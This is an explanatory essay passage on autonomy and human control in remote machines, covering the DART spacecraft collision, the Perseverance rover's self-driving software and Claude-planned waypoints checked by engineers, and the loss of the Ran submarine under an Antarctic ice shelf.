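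A late, poorly documented change to the reset logic had also made the software use the receiver's velocity measurement for the first time. Most of the team thought the software ignored this measurement, so the people who tested and modelled the receiver saw no need to correct it. The specification required the navigation software to cope with velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it could not cope with an error of 0.6 metres per second.

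Croomes told reporters that American export controls had made it hard for Orbital Sciences to talk freely with the receiver's British manufacturer, according to SpaceNews (2006). He also said the designers had not followed the advice of experts the project was paying. NASA had bought DART as a cheap, risky experiment and left most design decisions to the contractor, so the people who set the spacecraft's limits were mostly those who had built it. Few outsiders checked their work, as its managers had ruled that independent tests of some components were outside the remit of NASA's own oversight team.

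Rumford reported in 2003 that simulations showed the design to be "exceptionally tolerant" of severe disturbances, including navigation outages. An outage is easier to handle than a small bias, though, because the software can detect that data are missing. DART carried a second unit with its own GPS receiver in case the main one failed, but a main receiver that kept reporting a slightly wrong velocity would not obviously trigger a switch.

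### The collision

DART's docking sensor shone lasers at MUBLCOM and located the reflections. At long range it gave only the target's direction. It would start to measure distance as well once DART passed through a waypoint 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. The software defined this waypoint as a sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor never started measuring distance.

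The sensor kept supplying accurate directions, so DART aimed straight at MUBLCOM, but it still relied on the faulty GPS-based estimate for distance. It struck the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

Nearly four minutes later, DART calculated that its nitrogen was almost gone and began its planned departure. That calculation was wrong too, since about 30% of the nitrogen remained. Nobody on the ground yet knew of the collision. The impact had pushed MUBLCOM into a slightly higher orbit, but it restarted and resumed operating. DART had met none of its 14 requirements for flying close to the target.

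In *DART AVGS Performance*, Howard and Bryan defend the docking sensor, which worked in every mode that DART used. The sensor also recorded up to six bright spots of reflected light. As DART approached, the spots from different parts of MUBLCOM moved apart. After the mission, engineers used their spacing to calculate the distance and an impact speed of about 1.4 metres per second. So DART was collecting evidence of an impending collision, but no software on board used it to detect one.

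### Why collision avoidance failed

DART's collision avoidance system activated 1 minute 23 seconds before impact. If DART was already closing at 1.5 metres per second, it was then about 125 metres from MUBLCOM. A rough calculation suggests that this was far enough to stop. DART had a mass of 362 kilograms, and Rumford lists thrusters of 3.6 newtons each. Two of them firing against the motion would have stopped its approach within about 57 metres, in about 75 seconds, using less than a kilogram of nitrogen.

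But the avoidance system took the spacecraft's position and speed from the same navigation data as the guidance system. An instruction to back away would do little good if that data wrongly showed the spacecraft already backing away. The coal cutter has the same weakness because it relies on a single methane meter.

Suppose, for illustration, that the navigation data are dangerously wrong on one approach in 100, and that a separate distance sensor is also wrong on one in 100. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on one approach in 10,000. A check that uses the navigation data itself will be wrong every time those data are wrong, so it gives no protection against this kind of error. A second sensor helps less than the calculation implies, because real faults are seldom completely unrelated. For example, one team may make the same mistake in both systems.

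The board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind detect impending collisions without relying at all on their main navigation sensors. Some nuclear robots take this remedy further. The board also criticised the fault analysis, which had considered what would happen if a navigation component stopped working but not if it worked badly.

### What a command link would have changed

Ground staff noticed something odd about the navigation during the rendezvous, while DART was still tens of kilometres from MUBLCOM. When it began its final approach, they could see it was burning far too much fuel. The collision came nearly three hours later. With a command link, they could have told DART to stay where it was, even without knowing what was wrong.

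Repairing DART would have been harder. Restoring the old gain would probably have worked, but someone would first have had to suspect the gain, and the board needed four and a half months to establish the causes. Operators also could not have counted on a last-minute rescue, because DART calculated its own position incorrectly, and anyone relying on that position would have seen the spacecraft moving safely away.

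Orbital Express, a 2007 mission using a pair of American military test satellites, supports the case for a command link. The satellites practised rendezvous and capture with the same type of docking sensor as DART's. In May a computer glitch disrupted navigation during one attempt. The team stopped for almost a month to study the problem and then completed the mission's objectives, SpaceNews reported. Boeing's summary lists both autonomous and ground-commanded aborts among the manoeuvres performed. The mission still demonstrated autonomous flight, since the satellites flew much of it by themselves even though people could interrupt them.

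### Could DART have corrected itself?

DART can also serve as evidence for the other side, because it arguably adjusted itself too little. The board found that much of DART's software came from Orbital Sciences' Pegasus rocket and consisted mainly of a timed sequence of fixed commands, which could not adapt to unexpected inputs.

DART's software could have checked the reported velocity against the change in measured position. Over 100 seconds, a bias of 0.6 metres per second produces a discrepancy of 60 metres, which is easy to distinguish from a scatter of a few metres. An estimator can then treat the bias as one more unknown and subtract it. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends estimating sensor biases this way. DART could also have compared its two GPS receivers. The comparison could not have shown which receiver was wrong, but a disagreement would have been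 a reason to stop.

Letting DART raise its own gain might have ended the resets, although the X-15 shows that a machine can also adjust a gain to the wrong value. A simpler rule, to back off and wait after three resets, would have been safer. But waiting would have done little for DART, which ran on batteries, could operate for only a day, and could receive no help. A safe state is much more useful when someone can use the time to repair the fault.

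Better self-adjustment would therefore probably have corrected this bias as well as a command link could, and faster. But designers can build in corrections only for the types of error they anticipate, and most of DART's team did not know that the velocity mattered. A link, which DART could have had as well as better self-adjustment, would have given people a chance to correct errors that nobody had anticipated, provided the errors developed over hours.

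### How later spacecraft handle bad readings

Orbital Sciences went on to build Cygnus, an uncrewed cargo craft for the International Space Station. Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues (2011), in *A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS*, describe three layers of protection against bad readings. Each sensor first tests itself. Software then compares duplicate sensors, so with three gyroscopes it can identify one that disagrees with the other two. It permanently excludes a sensor that produces too many faults within a set period. Finally, the estimator checks whether each reading is close enough to the value it predicted.

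That last test uses the variances that set a Kalman filter's gain. If the prediction is typically off by 3 metres and the measurement by 4, the two should typically differ by √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres. An estimator that rejects differences more than three times this size will discard any reading more than 15 metres from its prediction.

The danger is that the prediction may be wrong and the measurement right. In April 2023 a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace crossed the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude jumped by about 3 kilometres. The reading was correct, but the software treated it as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The lander slowed for touchdown about 5 kilometres too high, ran out of fuel and fell. As with DART, a late change, in this case to the landing site, had not been adequately simulated.

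In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) recommend that operators be able to overrule this test. For each type of measurement, a command should let operators leave the decision to the software, block the data or force the software to use it. They also advise saving earlier estimates, so that an estimator can restart from one of those instead of from whatever a sensor reports. According to NASA's 2020 bulletin, engineers should be able to send new tuning values to a spacecraft without interrupting its navigation. But Carpenter and D'Souza warn that decisions about ground systems and communications often prevent engineers from changing key values.

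Cygnus switches from GPS to its laser rangefinder once the rangefinder's readings have proved consistent and the navigation estimate has settled, whereas DART had to fly through a small sphere of space before it would switch sensors. Mission control must approve each major stage of the approach. An operator can order an abort at any time, and the onboard software orders one if Cygnus is about to leave the region from which it can safely escape. This automatic abort uses the same navigation estimate that guides the craft, so it relies on the earlier checks to keep out bad readings and is less independent than DART's investigators wanted.

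In September 2025 a larger version, Cygnus XL, shut down its main engine too early during two burns on the way to the station. NASA said an early warning system had stopped the engine because of a conservative safeguard in the software settings. The engine was working properly, and the craft waited at a safe distance behind the station. On a spacecraft without a command link, such a setting could have ended the mission. Engineers at Northrop Grumman, which now owns the former Orbital Sciences business, found the cause and changed the plan from the ground. NASA says they adjusted the length of the burns, but according to Spaceflight Now's *NG-23* they adjusted the sensitivity of the fault detection software. Cygnus XL reached the station two days after the shutdowns.

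## The Mars rover that drives itself

Unlike DART, NASA's Perseverance rover gets new orders from Earth almost every day, but nobody can help it during a drive because signals take minutes to arrive. The six-wheeled, car-sized rover landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. By 11 October 2026 it had covered 45.22 kilometres, the most of any vehicle on another world, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Its own software chose the path for most of that distance.

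### Who decides what

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which built the rover, plan each day's activities. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, describes how the engineers plan a long drive. They mark orbital images with waypoints for the rover to reach, "keep-in" zones it must not leave and "keep-out" zones it must not enter. They also set numerical limits, such as how far the rover may tilt and when it must stop for the day. The rover then finds its own way from one waypoint to the next.

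People let the rover choose its path around rocks because they can't see the ground well enough to do it themselves. The orbital images show details no smaller than about 25 centimetres, so a rock tall enough to scrape the rover's underside may cover only a pixel or two. The rover's cameras show such rocks clearly, but only from nearby. If people had to approve the path around each rock, the rover could drive no further in a day than they could see in its latest pictures.

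### How the rover finds a path

The navigation software is called ENav, short for Enhanced Navigation. It works in a repeating cycle.

1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground from two slightly different positions. The software calculates how far away each point is from how much it shifts between the two images.
2. From these distances it builds a map of ground height, looking up to 15 metres ahead.
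3. It lays out a branching tree of candidate paths ahead of the rover.
4. It gives each path a cost for reaching the goal and sorts the list, cheapest first.
5. Working down the list, it runs a slower check on whether the wheels and body would clear the ground.
6. It stops checking once it has used up a set number of checks and found at least one safe path. If it has found none by then, it carries on down the list.
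7. The rover drives along the chosen path while the software processes new images and plans again. If every candidate fails, the rover stops and reports that it has no path.

The sorting matters because the rover's main computer is slow. Its radiation-resistant chip runs at 133 megahertz, a small fraction of a phone's speed. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) explains that the check must cover dozens of rover positions along hundreds of paths. *MLNav* (2022) points out that ENav may miss the best path if it is too far down the list. This slows the rover but does not make it less safe, since it only takes paths that have passed the check.

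An exact check must calculate how six wheels on a jointed suspension settle on uneven ground, which takes many rounds of approximation. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, replace this with a quick calculation of the worst case. The software draws a box around each wheel's expected position, large enough to allow for slipping, and uses the ground heights inside it.

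Suppose, for illustration, that the rover's underside rides 60 centimetres above its wheels' points of contact. If the lowest ground in the boxes is 5 centimetres below the surrounding surface, and a rock under the body rises 32 centimetres above that surface, the worst-case clearance is

$$60 - 5 - 32 = 23 \text{ cm}$$

ENav originally required 25 centimetres, so it would have rejected this path, even though the wheels would probably stand higher than in the worst case. In 2024 engineers concluded that the extra margin was unnecessary and lowered the requirement to 20 centimetres, which this path would meet. Such a cautious check seldom lets the rover hit anything, but it can rule out every path across ground the rover could have crossed.

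ENav also allows for errors in the rover's estimated position. The estimate becomes less certain as the rover drives, so the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones. Eventually the uncertainty leaves no permitted path, and the rover stops. An error larger than the software expects could still take the rover into a forbidden zone.

### Limits that only people can change

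Although ENav is complex, it follows fixed rules. It can change the rover's path and steering, but only people on Earth can move the keep-out zones or relax the limits on tilt, clearance and slip.

For the first three years, ENav could not plan a path that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees. Engineers raised this limit to 20 degrees in April 2024 and 24 in August, as the rover headed for the steep rim of the crater. Before the second change, they ran thousands of simulated drives. They left unchanged a separate hard limit that stops the rover if its measured tilt reaches 25 degrees. The software checks the tilt eight times a second using accelerometers, which sense the direction of gravity. A different sensor can therefore catch the mistake if ENav misjudges a slope from its camera images. DART's collision avoidance lacked this protection because it used the same bad data as its guidance.

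People also adjust ENav to the local ground. ENav uses a table that predicts how much the wheels will slip at each angle of tilt. Slip is the share of the wheels' turning that produces no forward movement, so at 80% slip the rover advances one metre when its wheels turn far enough for five. Since autumn 2024 the team has been able to choose a different table for each region, using slip measured there, and can then let the rover continue at up to 80% slip instead of 60%. In effect, people act as the outer loop of an adaptive controller. They are far slower than the X-15's gain changer but can test a new setting before the rover uses it.

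Engineers don't always foresee the effects of changing the rover's settings. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that settings meant to protect the brakes later caused repeated faults in the steering motors, until engineers lengthened a timer. As with DART, a change made to solve one problem had created another, but this time the new problem only interrupted some drives.

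The team was also more careful than DART's team about untested changes. When new driving software was ready in 2025, JPL had removed motors from its test rover for durability trials, so engineers could not finish testing it. They sent the software to Mars that August but kept the untested features switched off.

### How much of the driving is autonomous?

By 28 October 2024 about 90% of Perseverance's 32.1 kilometres of driving had "used ENav to evaluate the terrain", according to a paper on the software that IFLScience quotes. The figure for Curiosity, the similar rover that landed in 2012, was about 6%. But evaluating the terrain is not the same as choosing the path. Maimone and colleagues break down the distance to 11 December 2025 by drive mode:

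| Mode | What the rover does about hazards it detects | Distance | Share of total | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Drives around them | 31.9 km | 75.3% | 93 m/h |
| GUARDED | Stops before reaching them | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 91 m/h |
| UNGUARDED | Ignores them and follows the path from Earth | 9.9 km | 23.4% | 82 m/h |
| AVOID_KOZ | Avoids only the zones people have marked | 0 km | 0% | – |

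The 90% includes unguarded drives, on which the software mapped the ground but did not affect where the rover went. Such drives made up about 15% of the distance by September 2024, according to Verma and colleagues' figures. The rover could choose its own path for about three-quarters of the distance, which is still at least twelve times Curiosity's share.

The table also shows that autonomous driving is no slower than following a path planned on Earth, though it was much slower on earlier rovers. NASA says that Sojourner, the first Mars rover, had to stop every 13 centimetres to assess the ground, and its successors Spirit and Opportunity had to stop every half metre. Perseverance has a second computer just for processing images, so it can plan while it moves.

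On 19 June 2025 the rover drove 411.7 metres in one Martian day, a record, and chose its own path for 403 of them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) puts the driving time at about 4 hours 24 minutes. People contributed a good deal to the record by arranging for the rover to set off as soon as its motors were warm and using the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of its cameras for longer.

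### Through the boulders at Snowdrift Peak

The rover's crossing of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in the summer of 2023 is better evidence that it needs to choose its own path. The field was about half a kilometre wide. The straight route through it, with two stops to examine boulders, measured 520 metres, but the rover drove 759 metres. Much of the extra distance came from avoiding rocks that did not appear in the orbital images, so nobody could have planned the whole path in advance.

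The crossing took six sols (Martian days, each about 40 minutes longer than Earth's), not counting those spent on science. Tyler Del Sesto, a JPL engineer who had worked on the software for seven years, estimated that this was "probably 12 sols faster" than Curiosity would have managed. Curiosity never made this drive, so the comparison is an expert's guess, and it comes from someone who helped build the newer system.

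Total distances suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Perseverance passed Curiosity's total in May 2025, covering the distance about three times as fast. Maimone and colleagues attribute its faster pace partly to its computers and partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites.

### When the rover stopped and people took over

Most stops are routine. Every autonomous drive is supposed to end when its time runs out, and a "no path" stop is usually the correct response to something the rover should not drive over. The stops become a problem when they happen day after day.

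On 20 March 2024, Perseverance reached rocky, sloping ground that ENav's cautious settings would not let it cross. For two months, people planned each drive themselves, and only as far as they could see was safe. Their 35 drives averaged 43 metres a day, compared with 130 for all autonomous drives up to then. This comparison unfairly favours ENav, because people were driving on ground that ENav could not cross. ENav had failed by being too cautious, and people could correct that from Earth.

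That autumn the rover struggled with a loose slope of 15 to 20 degrees on its way up the crater rim. ENav's height map shows the shape of the ground but not how firm it is, much as driverless mine trucks could detect obstacles but not a slippery road. Unlike the trucks, the rover has software that compares successive camera images to measure how far it has actually moved, and it stops if its wheels are slipping too much. This protected the rover but did not get it up the hill. The route's human planners had also misjudged the slope, expecting an easy climb. They eventually got the rover up by driving it across the slope, and sometimes backwards, towards firmer ground with rocks showing through.

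A few weeks later, the rover's method of measuring its movement failed. It had worked 99.83% of the time over the mission, but a 75-metre stretch of ground had so few features that the software could find nothing to track from one image to the next. The method failed 34 times there, which was 42% of its failures in the mission to December 2025. The rover stopped early on two drives. For the third, people switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. After 26 metres the rover reached ground with more features, and the measurements became reliable again.

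The engineers had grounds for thinking it was safe to switch off the protection, although doing so because it kept interrupting work sounds like what the managers at Yangjiazhai did with the methane sensors. The rover was designed to be able to free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground had proved firm. The engineers also replaced the protection with a looser one instead of leaving the rover with none.

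### A route planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres using waypoints chosen by Claude, a generative AI model made by the American company Anthropic. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. R&D World reports that Claude wrote the waypoints in the markup language that JPL uses for rover commands.

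Before sending the plan, engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says they did this to ensure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. According to ARY News' *NASA uses Anthropic’s Claude AI to navigate Perseverance rover on Mars*, the engineers made only minor corrections, in places where they had ground-level pictures.

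ARY News also describes the drives as the first time a large language model had "piloted a car-sized robot", which is misleading. Claude, which had learned from data, did its work on Earth before the rover moved, when people had time to check it. On Mars, ENav still chose the path between waypoints using fixed rules, and people could not check its choices in time. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternatives ENav considered on the second drive.

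ENav would also have limited the harm from many bad waypoints. If Claude had put one beyond a boulder, the rover would have gone around it or stopped. A waypoint in soft sand would have been more dangerous, because ENav can't detect soft ground and the rover can react only once it starts to slip. Spirit became stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude would make that kind of mistake, since most routes planned by people also succeed.

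Signal delay justifies letting ENav steer on Mars, but it doesn't justify replacing the people who plan routes on Earth. AI is used there to save labour. Vandi Verma of JPL hopes that such tools will help rovers drive kilometres at a time "while minimizing operator workload". Between September 2024 and December 2025 the team lost 25 members, more than half its staff, through layoffs, budget cuts and other departures, and it could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Saving labour is a reasonable aim, but if the remaining staff also have less time to check the AI's plans, their checks will protect the rover less.

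### Letting the rover find its own position

In 2026 the rover took over another job from people, matching its pictures to an orbital map to work out where it is. Uncertainty about its position grows as it drives, and this used to limit how far it could go before someone on Earth did the matching. A successful match cuts the uncertainty to a metre or two, which shrinks the keep-out zones that the uncertainty had enlarged and lets the rover drive on.

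A false match would be worse than none, because the rover would shrink those zones around the wrong position. This could happen because the calculation runs on a commercial phone-type processor that JPL installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times faster than the main computer but has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 memory cells that could flip from 1 to 0 within seconds. They blocked off the faulty memory and made the rover repeat the calculation until two answers agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres.

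On 2 February 2026, after the rover had driven 159 metres autonomously, the first attempt failed a memory check. The next two gave identical answers, and the rover accepted the result. Agreement between attempts protects well against random memory errors, but not against a mistake in the map, which would cause the same error in every attempt.

By October the newest software could check the rover's position in the middle of a drive, according to Mark Maimone, deputy leader of the team that operates the rover. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the rover had broken the distance record by "making its own decisions about the path". The next obstacle is Sun glare, which blinds the cameras and forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun.

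### Why a rover can stop and a lander cannot

Nearly all of ENav's protections end with the rover stopping. This works because a parked rover is safe. The rocks around it don't move, there is no traffic, and Perseverance gets its power from plutonium, so it doesn't need to reach sunlight. Unlike DART, it can wait for help from Earth.

In November 2026, the rover showed how useful waiting can be. Faults disabled both of the radios it uses to relay data through orbiters (Jspace News, *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults*, 2026). It paused its science work and communicated directly with Earth while engineers investigated. On 8 December, NASA (2026) announced that the rover had resumed science.

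A craft that is landing cannot safely stop and wait. Even one hovering a kilometre above Mars would hit the ground about 23 seconds after its engines shut down, at roughly 310 kilometres an hour. Hovering can only delay the descent, because it burns fuel, and the lander that ispace lost over the Moon fell when its fuel ran out. Designers can program a rover to stop whenever the safe action is uncertain, and accept many unnecessary stops, but they have to make a lander choose the best available action even when its readings conflict. Perseverance itself had to land this way in 2021 before it could start driving so cautiously.

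Stopping does not always protect a machine on the ground either. The rover has to stop before its wheels dig in, so it measures its slip as it drives. Standing still did not help Spirit once it was stuck, because it ran on solar power and could not turn its panels towards the low winter Sun. It stopped communicating in 2010.

### What is at stake when nobody is nearby

If Perseverance makes a mistake that ends its mission, no one will be hurt. Several factual premises of the case against self-adjustment still apply to the rover, but the moral premise about endangering others barely applies. The loss would fall on the agency that chose the risk, the taxpayers who funded the rover and the scientists who want the results.

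NASA can weigh the risk of losing the rover against the work it gets done. Suppose the rover has 2,000 working days left and crossing a boulder field autonomously saves 12 of them. That is 0.6% of its remaining life, so the crossing is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the rover by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A mining company can't reason this way about a road crew, because extra production does not compensate a worker for being killed.

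NASA managers have been reluctant to alter Perseverance's software because the rover carries rock samples that a later mission may collect, and they want it to be working when that mission arrives. By early 2026 Perseverance had received two small software patches, about one every 30 months, whereas Curiosity received 13 in its first ten years, about one every nine months.

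## The submarine lost under an Antarctic ice shelf

A robot submarine beneath an ice shelf cannot receive instructions, so it cannot park and wait for them as Perseverance can when it finds no safe path. It has to find its own way out before its batteries run down. In early 2024 the University of Gothenburg in Sweden lost a submarine called Ran that had been mapping the underside of the ice, and nobody knows why it did not come back.

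An ice shelf is the floating end of a glacier. Warm seawater in the cavity, the space between the shelf and the seabed, melts the ice from below. As the shelf thins, it does less to hold back the land ice behind it, which then slides into the sea faster and raises sea levels.

### No way up

In open water, a robot submarine in trouble can float to the surface, get its position from GPS and radio its ship. Under an ice shelf, it would float up against ice 200 to 500 metres thick. Seawater blocks GPS signals and radio from the ship, and sound carries little data over the distance to the ship.

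An emergency procedure that is safe in one place can be fatal in another. Autosub3, a British underwater vehicle, once abandoned a dive in open water and surfaced because of a fault in its internal network. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009), the more pessimistic group of experts put the chance of losing the vehicle at 84% if the same thing happened under an ice shelf. In *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009), Autosub3's own engineers saw "no hope of recovery" if it failed 60 kilometres inside a cavity under the ice.

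A cable would restore contact, but one trailing many kilometres into a cavity could snag on the ice whenever the vehicle turned. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes a team that kept a light tether on its vehicle under sea ice, which is usually only a few metres thick, so the team could cut a hole in it.

The vehicle also has to work out its own position by adding up its movements since its last GPS reading. Ran measured its speed by bouncing sound off the seabed or the ice. The echo comes back at a slightly different pitch, and for a beam pointing along the direction of travel the shift is

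$$\Delta f = \frac{2 f v}{c}$$

where *f* is the frequency of the sound, *v* the vehicle's speed and *c* the speed of sound in water. At Ran's frequency of 500 kilohertz, a speed of 1 metre a second shifts the pitch by about 670 hertz. (The real beams slant, so the shift is smaller.) Any error in the speed accumulates. If the measurement is wrong by 1 centimetre a second, the estimated position drifts by 36 metres an hour, or more than 860 metres in a day.

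This method needs a solid surface within about 100 metres. Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues (2024), in *Swirls and scoops*, report that Ran sometimes lost track of the ice when it passed beneath a fracture, and that its position estimate was then wrong by up to 300 metres. Without a solid surface, the vehicle can measure only its speed through the water, which is itself moving. The fastest current Ran met was about 0.25 metres a second, which would carry a vehicle that did not correct for it 300 metres off course in 20 minutes. Ran's software estimated the current, so Ran should have drifted more slowly. The researchers reduced the errors afterwards by reprocessing the data, including GPS readings from the end of each dive, but during the dive Ran had to steer by the uncorrected position.

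### Mapping the underside of Dotson

Ran was a seven-metre version of the Hugin, an underwater vehicle made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. In 2022 it explored the cavity under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. Over 27 days it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres and reached 17 kilometres into the cavity, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. It made several dives, spending more than 24 hours at a time without communication.

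The researchers built up to the difficult dives in stages.

1. They used satellite images to find the edge of the ice and any large icebergs, and chose safe places to launch and recover Ran.
2. On three early dives Ran followed the seabed and measured the ice from a distance, with a sonar that could reach 1,000 metres.
3. On the mapping dives it went straight down to the seabed and followed it into the cavity.
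4. Once inside, it climbed towards the ice and surveyed the underside with a sonar pointing upwards.
5. It then went back down, followed the seabed out and surfaced.

This route kept Ran close to a solid surface for as much of the dive as possible. The four mapping dives covered 140 square kilometres of ice in enough detail to show features a few metres across. No crewed vessel could have explored the cavity at acceptable risk. Satellites observe only the top of the ice, and a borehole samples the water at a single point.

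Wåhlin and colleagues found that the west of the shelf, which loses about 15 metres of ice a year from below, has a smooth underside and fast currents. In the centre and east, where the loss is about 1 metre a year, the water is slow and has left flat terraces with steep edges. They also found teardrop-shaped hollows in the west, 20 to 300 metres long, which nobody had seen before and which do not show on the surface. Existing models of melting leave out several of the processes that seem to have made these shapes, so the maps are relevant to forecasts of sea level.

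### What Ran could decide for itself

People programmed Ran's route before each dive. Along the route, Ran used feedback to control its speed, depth and heading, which is the simplest form of self-adjustment. It must also have had some rules for emergencies, since Kongsberg promises "more robust emergency decision support" in Ran's replacement. Other under-ice vehicles give a better idea of what such rules contain.

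Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* describes the safeguards on nupiri muka, an Australian vehicle that explored under the Sørsdal glacier in Antarctica. It can change its behaviour if the water gets too shallow. If a sensor fails, it switches to a backup or heads home, depending on how serious the failure is. It monitors its battery so that it can get back in time, and timers and geographical boundaries limit how long it can travel and where. In unknown territory, the safest way home may be the way it came, even if another route looks shorter, because the vehicle has already got through that way.

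On one dive beneath the Pine Island Glacier in 2009, Autosub3 travelled inwards until the gap between seabed and ice shrank to a set minimum, then turned round, as its rules required. The planners could not have reliably fixed that turning point in advance, because they had assumed the seabed was fairly flat until Autosub3 found a ridge about 300 metres high.

Such rules can fail. On its fourth dive under that glacier, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in when its collision avoidance did not work. The impact damaged its nose and some of its sensors, but it ended the dive early and returned to the meeting point on its own.

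### The last dive

The team took Ran back to Dotson in January 2024 to see what had changed. Ran successfully repeated one of its 2022 dives, but on the last dive planned for the expedition, it did not appear at the meeting point. The crew of the South Korean icebreaker Araon searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, and found nothing.

Accounts differ on when Ran was lost. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme Ran contributed to, gives the first weekend of February, while the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives January. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the expedition, thinks Ran is very likely still deep under the ice shelf. In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, she suspects it "ran into trouble, and then something prevented it from getting out".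 Nobody has established where it stopped, what the trouble was, or whether a fault or the ice came first.

Investigators may never learn more about the loss of Ran, because the records of its last dive are on board the vehicle. Even though DART, the spacecraft that collided with its target in 2005, sent data to the ground throughout its mission, investigators needed months to explain the collision. Autosub2, a British vehicle, was also lost under an Antarctic ice shelf, the Fimbulisen, in 2005. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributed the loss to a technical failure but could not say which one because nobody could recover the vehicle and examine it.

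### Would freedom to re-plan have saved it?

If ice blocked the submarine's way out, the ability to choose another route might have saved it. In August 2004, Autosub2 was returning from a 24-hour dive under Arctic sea ice when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its planned path. Pebody (2008), in *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration*, reports that it found a way round after three attempts. A vehicle that could only follow its programmed route would probably have been stuck there.

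If Ran had lost its position, the same freedom could have made things worse. A planner whose data place the exit to the north when it is to the west will search for routes north. Retracing the outward path is somewhat safer, but it also depends on knowing where that path was.

If something broke, no plan would have helped. Brito and Griffiths list the five faults that the more optimistic experts considered most dangerous under an ice shelf, and none was a bad choice of route. The worst, with a 98% chance of losing the vehicle, was a loose line that wrapped round the propulsion motor and jammed it. The others were two failures of steering surfaces, a failure of the internal network, and an occasion when Autosub3 headed off out of control after engineers had removed a sensor.

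This list is biased, though, because all five faults occurred in open water, where no ice could trap a vehicle. Autosub3 hit the ice within a few dives of going under it. So better avoidance and a limited freedom to detour seem worth having, with a retreat along the known path if the detour fails. These measures could help prevent only some kinds of loss, and nobody knows whether Ran's was one of them.

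### Estimating the risk before a dive

Wåhlin drew confidence from more than 40 earlier missions under ice, but that clean record cannot rule out a 7% chance of loss on each mission. A vehicle facing that risk would still survive 40 missions about one time in 20.

Brito and Griffiths get more out of a short record by counting faults as well as losses. The method, set out more fully by Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, starts with every fault in the vehicle's history. Eight outside experts estimated how likely each fault would have been to cause the loss of Autosub3 if it had happened under an ice shelf. The engineers then combined these judgements into a survival curve, which gives the chance that the vehicle is still safe after a given distance:

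$$S(r) = \prod_{r_i < r}\left(1 - \frac{P_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *P*ᵢ is the chance that fault *i* would have caused a loss, *r*ᵢ is the distance at which the fault occurred, and *n*ᵢ is the number of dives that reached at least that distance.

Take an invented vehicle with ten past dives. One dive had a fault at 20 kilometres, when all ten were still going, and the experts give it a 40% chance of causing a loss. Another had a fault at 60 kilometres, which only five dives reached, and they give that one 50%. The chance of surviving beyond 60 kilometres is

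$$\left(1 - \frac{0.4}{10}\right)\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{5}\right) = 0.96 \times 0.90 = 0.864$$

so the risk of loss is about 14%, although none of the ten dives ended in one.

Before the 2009 expedition, the director of Britain's National Oceanography Centre, which owned Autosub3, set the acceptable risk of losing it at 20% for the full set of dives the scientists wanted. The first estimates were 53% using the optimists' judgements and 86% using the pessimists'. The engineers redesigned a faulty actuator and removed its faults from the data. They also assumed that ten short trial runs would go without a fault, and monitored the vehicle from the ship over the first stretch of each dive, before it went under the ice.

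Monitoring works because faults tend to appear early, while the crew can still recover the vehicle. After the collision, Brito and Griffiths updated their data and fitted a smooth curve:

$$S(x) = e^{-(x/3055)^{0.5716}}$$

with *x* in kilometres. Because the exponent 0.5716 is less than 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the dive goes on. On this curve the first 48 kilometres are slightly more dangerous than the next 100. To find the risk of the unmonitored part, one divides the chance of surviving the whole dive by the chance of surviving the monitored stretch, and subtracts the result from 1:

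| Dive | Chance of loss under the ice |
|---|---|
| 100 km under ice, no monitoring | 13% |
| 100 km in total, first 48 km monitored | 5% |
| 48 km monitored, then 100 km under ice | 8% |

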